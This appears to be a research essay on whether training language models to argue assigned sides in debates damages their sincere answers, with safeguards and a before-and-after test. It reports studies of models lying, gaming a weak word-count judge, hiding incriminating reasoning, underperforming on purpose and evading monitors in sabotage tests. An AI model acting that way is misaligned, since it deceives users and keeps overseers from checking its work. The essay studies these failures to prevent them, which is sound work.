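The cues differ in strength. For the models trained with a stated purpose, the cue was a remark that the questioner was preparing materials for a class. In the last row, it was the training prompt, which contains an explicit request for malice, so some of the 48.1% may come from the model following instructions. Results also differ between the two stated-purpose rows, and GPT-4o hardly reacted to the cue. Evidently, a model given permission for a behavior in training can keep a habit that a cue triggers, but how much of the habit remains depends on the model.

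The second row is relevant to a precaution Arnesen and colleagues took, which was to mix general instructions into their debate transcripts. Dubiński and colleagues report that David Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of preventing emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, including a KL penalty, and got the best results by mixing in carefully chosen general examples. But in the GPT-4o experiment, mixing kept ordinary tests from detecting the problem without removing it.

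The experiment on lying is the most informative for debate. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and everything else truthfully, then trained it on the confident falsehoods it wrote. They kept only answers with no word beginning with "a", because training the model on its unfiltered answers would have barely changed it. The 11.6% in the table was measured with the original instruction repeated. They observed no misalignment when they gave the model a similar but harmless instruction or told it to answer correctly.

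When GPT-4.1 trained on another model's lies instead of its own, misalignment under the original instruction was 21.6%. Learning from its own text also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek trained on Qwen's lies together with the reasoning behind each one. Adding the reasoning reduced misalignment under the original instruction to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier run without it. Reinforcement learning on debates normally uses the model's own speeches and often includes reasoning, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to its effects. Training on other debaters' transcripts uses neither the model's own speeches nor its reasoning.

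These experiments mainly counted harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions. They leave open whether the model would also get more trivia questions wrong after the instruction was removed, which is closer to what a developer of debate models needs to know.

Asking a model to be honest can itself trigger misaligned answers. This happened when GPT-4.1 was told that it was a direct, honest assistant after it had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The same instruction had no such effect on untrained GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. In another experiment, the training prompt asked the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and later telling it never to do so could bring the unwanted character back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented word that marked the context for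 bad behaviour. Negating the training prompt often still triggered the behaviour, though this varied widely between training runs.

A sentence such as "The debate is over, so tell me honestly why the captain turned back" might work as a debate cue, because a model may react more to the mention of a debate than to the word "over".

Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts act as triggers. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered and compared it with the activity that the training examples had produced. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity of wording. In a second experiment, where the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, similarity of wording did not predict the habit, while internal similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and above.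 The results are correlational and cover only two habits in one family of models, but they suggest that a plain question could trigger advocacy even if it shares no words with the debate prompt.

### Training models to persuade

Persuasion training is closer to debate in its subject matter, but most studies of it do not measure sincere answers. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about a thousand persuasive arguments on harmless subjects, excluding any that the dataset marked as deceptive. Before and after fine-tuning, they had the model talk with a simulated user who doubted some claim. They did not instruct the model to persuade, and they counted how often it tried to.

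| Kind of claim | Tried to persuade, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The result for conspiracy claims matters most here because the model had trained only on arguments not marked as deceptive, yet it became far more willing to argue for claims that are mostly false. The lack of change for controversial claims is harder to interpret. The test counted only attempts to argue for the stated claim, so a model that had begun to argue just as hard for the opposite would have scored lower. The researchers also tried steering, which adds a pattern linked to persuasion to the model's internal activity without changing its weights, but this did not reliably increase persuasion.

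This is one training run on a small model, and trying to persuade someone of a claim isn't the same as giving it in answer to a sincere question. More importantly, the training examples contained no assigned role. Each one paired a user's claim with a one-sided argument for a reply, which taught the model to respond to claims that way. The experiment therefore resembles training on insecure code without a stated purpose. It shows that argumentative habits can spread when nothing marks them as advocacy, but not whether an announced role would have contained them.

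*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to testing what a model will say about facts it knows. The researchers gave a model positive information, negative information or none, and compared this with its claims. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Training on human feedback for user satisfaction reduced the association from 0.575 to 0.269. Yet multiple-choice questions indicated that the model could still pick out the truth, and that its beliefs had changed much less than its claims.

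Debate training also rewards a model for its effect on an audience, so it could produce the same split. The debater would then still recognise the storm as the right answer but say so less reliably. But the model in *Machine Bullshit* learned while talking to users in its ordinary role, with no prompt that set those conversations apart.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that further training that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. The paper measured accuracy during the persuasive conversations, so this is further evidence about dishonesty within the role.

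Results from reinforcement learning suggest that learned deception can stay fairly narrow. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), models practised games in which some players hide their identity. Hidden players raised their win rate from 51.9% to 74.4% against one opponent but stayed at 37.5% against another, so they seem to have learned what fools a particular opponent. This is weak reassurance, because a deceptive habit that fails to fool a new opponent could still appear in answers outside the game.

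Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work, but one of their runs bears on it. In that run, a critic prompted to mislead kept inventing errors, while the solver, which shared its weights, gained about as much accuracy as it did against an ordinary critic. The same weights can evidently mislead in one role and solve problems correctly in another, at least when each role has its own prompt and reward. A plain question outside the debate comes with neither, so we can't conclude from the solver's accuracy that the model still answers such questions honestly.

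### What an assigned side might protect against

An assigned side seems much like the stated purpose in Betley's control. The prompt gives the model a reason to argue for the mutiny that doesn't require it to be malicious or mistaken. By analogy, debate training should have little effect on sincere answers when nothing in the question resembles a debate.

Dubiński and colleagues suspect that permission works less well the more closely a behaviour is already associated with bad intent. In their experiments, models trained to imitate Hitler identified as him nearly 100% of the time when given the training prompt, while lies told on instruction led to misaligned answers in 11.6% of cases. Lawyers and students argue assigned sides without ill will, and a model's training text will include many examples of this. Arguing for B should therefore be among the easier habits to contain.

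The analogy is weaker in other respects. The person who asked for insecure code got what they wanted, whereas a debater is rewarded when a judge believes it. The lying experiment did not reward the model for convincing anyone. *Machine Bullshit* studied a reward that depended on the audience, but did not assign the model a role. Debate training combines an assigned role with a reward for being believed, and neither experiment shows whether the role would still protect the model under that reward.

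Invented evidence is a more serious problem. The assignment explains why the model would argue for the mutiny, but not why it would make up a threat from the first mate. If the prompt forbids invention and the judge believes the invented evidence anyway, training teaches the model to disobey its instructions. This is roughly the reverse of inoculation, and it is the case in which the insecure-code results give the most reason to expect dishonesty to spread beyond debate.

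A developer could apply the usual remedy of stating in the prompt that invention is allowed. This might protect sincere answers, but the judge could then trust only what software had checked. It would also weaken the KL penalty on invention, because the reference model would have the same permission.

A method from Ariana Azarbal and colleagues might avoid part of this trade-off. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, a model writes its answers under a strict prompt, then trains on them as though a permissive prompt had produced them. A debater trained this way would be rewarded for fewer fabrications, and any that remained would be paired with a prompt that allowed them. No published work appears to have tested the method with a debate judge.

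The last difficulty arises if the model trained to debate also answers users. A debate prompt like the one in the ship example contains a story, a question and two possible answers. A user who pastes in a story and asks which of two explanations is right has written something very similar. The experiments with cues suggest that advocacy would be most likely to leak into answers to prompts like these, even if the model's answers to general questions stayed honest. A developer can avoid this risk by discarding the debater after training and using a separate model to serve users.

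The reference escapes these risks if it already argues on instruction, because it then needs no training on transcripts.

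## Separating advocacy from sincere answers and testing the separation

A developer who needs one model to argue an assigned side and also answer plain questions honestly can mark the difference in the text, build it into the training objective, or use separate weights for the two tasks. Each option has drawbacks, and the developer can only find out whether it worked by testing the model before and after training.

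### Labelling every speech

The easiest way to separate advocacy from sincere answers is to label each speech, for example "Argument for answer B, assigned by the protocol". The debate program should add the label, because a debater trained to win may gain by leaving it out.

Many protocols put this information only in the debater's instructions. In 2026, Carro and colleagues told the debater in its prompt that it would argue for an assigned statement, and added, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." No model should mistake this for a request for its own opinion. But the speech may end up in a log file without the instruction.

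A consistent label also makes it easier for the model to tell debate prompts from plain questions, so debate training is less likely to change its answers to plain questions too. But the experiments on inoculation prompting suggest that a habit tied to a label can return when a prompt merely resembles that label. The label should also mark advocacy rather than sincerity, because a model that learned to give its own view only after the words "own view" might argue a side when a user asked a plain question.

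### A separate channel for the model's own view

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a "confession" that a model produces after its main answer. Prompted by a system message, the model reports which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and what the model was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

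After the debater assigned answer B has finished arguing, the developer could ask it which answer it thinks is right, how sure it is, and which of its statements have no basis in the story. The judge shouldn't see its answers during training, because the debater would then lose the round by admitting that the storm is right. A judge who saw them might also ignore the arguments and follow the model's opinion, much as jurors might follow a lawyer's personal opinion if lawyers could give one.

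OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, that is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 11% of its violations.

Another of OpenAI's experiments is more relevant to debate because it used a weak judge for both outputs. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge counted words badly. The model learned to write the required word count after each sentence, whatever the real length, and the judge increasingly accepted this. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate during training, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

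*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating is then more likely to be rewarded. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time, but a model that admits cheating can point to the line of code that does it. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, honesty is more likely to be rewarded.

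The explanation applies well to invented evidence. If the debater admits that the first mate never threatened anyone, a grader with the story can check. The explanation applies less well to the debater's opinion of which answer is right, because the grader may have no better way to check that than the debate judge does. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* raises this problem for confessions in general, since checking a model's report that nothing is wrong can be as hard as checking its original answer.

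The developer could score these opinions on questions with known answers, using the squared penalty from prover-estimator debate. This would reward accuracy, which differs slightly from honesty. A model that believed in the mutiny but expected the answer key to list "storm" would score better by answering "storm". The developer would also rely on the habit carrying over to questions without an answer key.

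The channel requires an extra output and an extra grading step for each speech. It also uses the same weights as the debater, so training the channel to admit faults could make the debater concede more often during the debate. Barak and colleagues found that, after training, the model was more likely to confess to bad behaviour on most tests, but apparently less likely on a test of deliberate underperformance. Most of the failures to confess on that test were borderline, with the model admitting that it had given wrong answers but not explaining why.

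### Why private reasoning is an uncertain substitute

A debater's hidden reasoning may not show which side it believes, so reading that reasoning is not a reliable substitute for the extra channel. The reasoning would reveal the model's view if it included a line like "the storm is obviously right, but I have to argue for the mutiny". But a competent advocate has little need to write that down. It can use all its reasoning to choose which sailor to quote, and the reward for winning doesn't encourage it to state what it believes.

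A model's reasoning may omit something that influenced its answer. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which hints influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, but the model mentioned them only 25% of the time.

Newer models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI still concluded that developers need auditing methods that don't depend on reading a model's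 reasoning.

The model's reasoning remains useful as a second source. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might confess honestly to everything a developer asks about and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about, which its reasoning might reveal. In their preliminary comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. However, confessions also worked when the model had written no reasoning.

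### Plain questions with their own penalty

A KL penalty on debate prompts alone leaves plain answers free to change. The developer can add plain questions to the training prompts and give them a penalty of their own:

expected debate reward − β × KL on debate prompts − γ × KL on plain questions

The plain questions need no reward. The policy answers them, and the training program penalises it for departing from the reference model's answers. Separate coefficients let the developer set the penalty on debate arguments (β) low enough for the debater to learn and the penalty on plain answers (γ) high enough to keep those answers steady.

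The protection covers only questions like those in the training set. Even there, the bound in *Evaluation and Restoration* is loose: it guarantees that accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point only if the average divergence on plain questions stays below 0.0002 nats. The actual change will often be much smaller than the bound allows, but the developer has to measure it. The penalty preserves the reference's mistakes along with its honesty.

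*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) shows why separate terms might help. Its penalty, calculated on the same examples that taught the new task, was quite effective at preventing broad misalignment, but it also kept models from learning an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. A separate penalty on plain questions should interfere less with learning to debate, though the paper didn't test one.

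The best method tested was to mix ordinary examples into the training data, choosing those whose good answers were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model. Randomly chosen examples protected less well and made the models' answers less coherent. A debate developer could adapt this selection method by training a throwaway debater without safeguards, then choosing plain questions whose correct answers it has become less likely to give.

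Some of the plain questions should look like debate prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Training on harmless conversations afterwards doesn't reliably fix this. Models that had learned to write insecure code still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues after 10,000 such conversations.

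### Separate weights

The strongest separation is to train a copy of the model for debate and leave the original to answer questions, because training the copy can't change the original's answers. Kenton and colleagues note that roles with shared weights may interfere with each other's learning, but that separate weights would double the memory needed.

An adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can switch on and off, uses fewer resources. The model argues for the mutiny as trained when the adapter is on, and switching it off restores the original model. Kaczér and colleagues point out that switching it off also provides the reference for the KL penalty with almost no extra memory. However, this guarantees the original behavior only in new conversations. If the developer switches the adapter off halfway through a debate, the original model still has the advocate's speeches in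 its context and may continue arguing the same side.

The drawback is that the model that answers questions learns nothing from the debates. This doesn't matter if the developer only wants a good debater, but Kenton and colleagues used debate to make the solver more accurate, and a solver with frozen weights couldn't improve. As a compromise, the developer could train the solver in the main weights and confine the critic to an adapter, so that training the critic to bluff wouldn't alter the solver's weights. Kenton and colleagues' results don't show whether the solver would learn as much that way.

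Dietz and colleagues put the honest role in the adapter instead. The adapter is off while the main model answers, then is switched on to review the answer and pass or fail it. They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to exploit fictional biases in its reward and to deny doing so. The model never admitted exploiting them when the adapter was off. When the adapter was on, it flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama that read the same answers caught 46.1% of the exploits.

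The comparison with ordinary Llama isn't quite fair, because nobody had trained that model to review answers. The adapter's written reviews are better evidence that it used the model's own knowledge, because they often named the fictional bias, such as a supposed preference for country populations in brackets. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the result from the best of several wordings of the request.

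With an honest adapter turned on, the model could read the speech for the mutiny and report that the threat was invented. Unlike confession training, the adapter couldn't make the debater concede more often, because it is off while the debater speaks. A version that processed the earlier text without the adapter took less compute, but overall accuracy fell from 96% to 85–87%.

### A reference for each role, or a choice of side

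The two penalties can also use different references. On debate prompts, the policy would stay close to a model that argues readily and doesn't invent evidence. On plain questions, it would stay close to the most honest model available, even if that model would refuse to argue for the mutiny. The developer then wouldn't need to find both qualities in one model.

Using a separate reference model for each role means keeping a second frozen model in memory and auditing both. The developer also has to decide which reference applies to prompts that fall between the roles. For example, a user's question about a pasted-in story should be treated as a plain question, even though it looks like a debate prompt. If the references behave very differently, the policy has to change its behavior sharply in response to small differences in wording. A single reference that already handles both debate and plain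 questions well is simpler.

Letting debaters choose their side removes only some of the advocacy, because in open debate one debater chooses an answer and the opponent must defend the other. A critic with no assigned side can avoid advocacy if its reward allows it to agree, but mistakes it shares with the model it critiques may then go unchallenged.

### When transcripts become training data

A developer may use debate speeches to train a later model, or publish them online, where another company may collect them. If the role labels are lost along the way, a speech arguing that the captain turned back because of a mutiny reads like any other confident account of why he did.

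Keeping only the winning speeches doesn't remove every argument for a wrong answer. If judges are right in 77% of debates, as in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, 23% of the winning speeches persuaded the judge of a wrong answer.

Labels can help because models learn from a statement's source as well as its content. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models fine-tuned on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two named sources learned to give the answers of the more reliable source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found a similar effect when only a random string indicated the source. Models learned new statements more readily when they followed a string that had previously marked true ones.

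These experiments used artificial data, but they suggest that a model could learn to discount speeches marked as assigned. It would need evidence that these speeches are unreliable, such as debates stored with the correct answer. The label should also appear in the text of every speech, because a note at the top of a file is lost when a training program cuts the file into pieces. If nobody can restore the labels, it is safer to leave the transcripts out of the training data.

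### A test before and after training

The following test compares a model's sincere answers with its advocacy:

1. Choose questions with checkable answers that won't appear in training. Lay some of them out like debate prompts, with a story and two possible answers.
2. Ask each question neutrally in new conversations, several times and in different words. Record the most common answer and the model's stated confidence.
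3. In separate conversations, have the model argue for each answer, using the prompt it will have in training.
4. At the end of each of these conversations, tell the model that its role is over and ask the question again.
5. Ask once more in a new conversation that contains nothing from the debate.
6. Train the model, then repeat all of this with the same questions, wording and grader.

Before training, any difference between the answers in steps 2 and 5 shows how much they vary by chance. If the answers in step 2 change after training, this suggests that a change in the weights is responsible. A difference between the answers in steps 4 and 5 suggests that the debate text had an effect.

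Accuracy is the share of sincere answers that are correct. Calibration is how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Debate training could damage calibration even if every answer stayed the same. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions. If it states 80% confidence each time, its average squared error is 0.16. If training leads it to state 95% confidence instead, that error rises to about 0.18.

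The developer measures invented evidence by counting the quotations and events that don't appear in the story and dividing by the number of speeches in which the model argued, excluding refusals and concessions. The developer should report refusal rates separately for debate prompts and plain questions, because a model can improve as a debater when it stops refusing to argue but get worse overall if it also starts refusing plain questions.

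The developer also needs a control, a copy trained for just as long on texts of similar length that contain no advocacy. The lengths should match because in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on differences in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also uses matched controls, pairing each harmful kind of training with a harmless one, and reports capability, coherence and refusal along with misalignment.

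### Telling a lie from a mistake

A wrong answer after training may be a lie or a mistake, and measuring accuracy can't show which. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate the two by first finding out what a model believes. They ask about a fact three times without any pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two questions about related details. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief and compare that belief with what the model says when a prompt gives it a reason to lie.

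In the ship example, such a prompt might tell the model that its team will be disqualified if it admits to favouring the storm, then ask for the model's own view. The prompt shouldn't include new evidence for the mutiny, because that could change the belief the test is meant to measure. The table assumes that the storm is the correct answer.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
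| Storm | Storm | Honest and accurate |
| Mutiny | Mutiny | Honest mistake |
| Storm | Mutiny | Lie |
| Mutiny | Storm | Lie that happens to be true |
| Storm | No clear answer | Evasion, counted separately |
| Inconsistent | Any | No settled belief, so not counted as a lie |

Among ten prominent models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on the smallest share of examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 on the largest (63%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a decline in honesty.

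The debate speeches shouldn't go into this comparison. Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play because it may not produce real deceit, and an announced debate is also obvious role-play.

The method has a weakness after debate training, because the habit of arguing a side could affect the neutral answers too. If the model says "mutiny" every time, it appears to have made an honest mistake. Indirect questions can help expose the problem. For example, the model might blame a mutiny whenever it is asked directly, but say that the captain's log for that day should mention the weather and no trouble with the crew. MASK would classify the model as having no settled belief and set the case aside. A debate developer should read such cases closely, since a habit of advocacy that had spread to neutral answers would produce this kind of inconsistency.

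Grading errors could also easily hide a small change. MASK's automated grading agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a validation sample. At that rate, 68 out of 500 labels would be wrong. Multiple-choice answers that a program can compare directly would avoid most of this problem.

### A worked example

Suppose the model answers 400 of 500 plain questions correctly before training and 385 afterwards, with 20 answers changing from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The net loss is 15 answers, or 3 percentage points.

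McNemar's test asks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 475 questions on which the model was right both times or wrong both times:

(20 − 5)² / (20 + 5) = 225 / 25 = 9

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is about 1 to 5 points.

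The test is this sensitive because it uses the same 500 questions before and after training. If the developer had asked a different 500 afterwards, a fall from 80% to 77% could easily have been chance.

The result is good evidence that this model became less accurate on questions like these, but it doesn't show that advocacy was responsible. If the control copy also lost 15 answers, the more likely cause would be an effect of further training in general. The result also doesn't show that the model lied on the 20 questions, because showing that would require the comparison of beliefs and statements. Finally, the result covers a single training run, and another run with a different random seed might lose more answers or none.

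An average can also hide where the damage is. If 100 of the questions were laid out like a debate prompt and included all 20 losses, the model would have lost a fifth of its answers on those questions and none on the others. If 20 answers changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero even though 40 answers had changed.

### What to do with the result

Before looking at the results, the developer should decide how large a loss is acceptable and what counts as arguing well. Arguing well here means producing usable arguments with little invented evidence, not just winning more often.

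| Arguments | Sincere answers | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Intact | Keep the model, and continue testing it with prompts that resemble debates |
| Good | Damaged | Use it only for debate, and let the original model answer questions |
| Poor | Intact | Check the refusal rate, then try a more willing reference or a smaller β |
| Poor | Damaged | Return to the original weights and fix the reward or judge before training again |

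If a model debates well but its answers to plain questions are damaged, a developer who can run two models can still use it for debate. A developer limited to one model can restart training from the original weights with a penalty on plain questions. Training the damaged model on honest answers would be quicker, but experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the damage might then appear only on prompts the test didn't include.

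When the arguments are poor but the sincere answers are intact, β can be lowered and γ left unchanged, because only β, the penalty on debate prompts, directly limits the arguments. When both are poor, lowering β would probably make things worse, because the model has already moved away from the reference without learning to argue.
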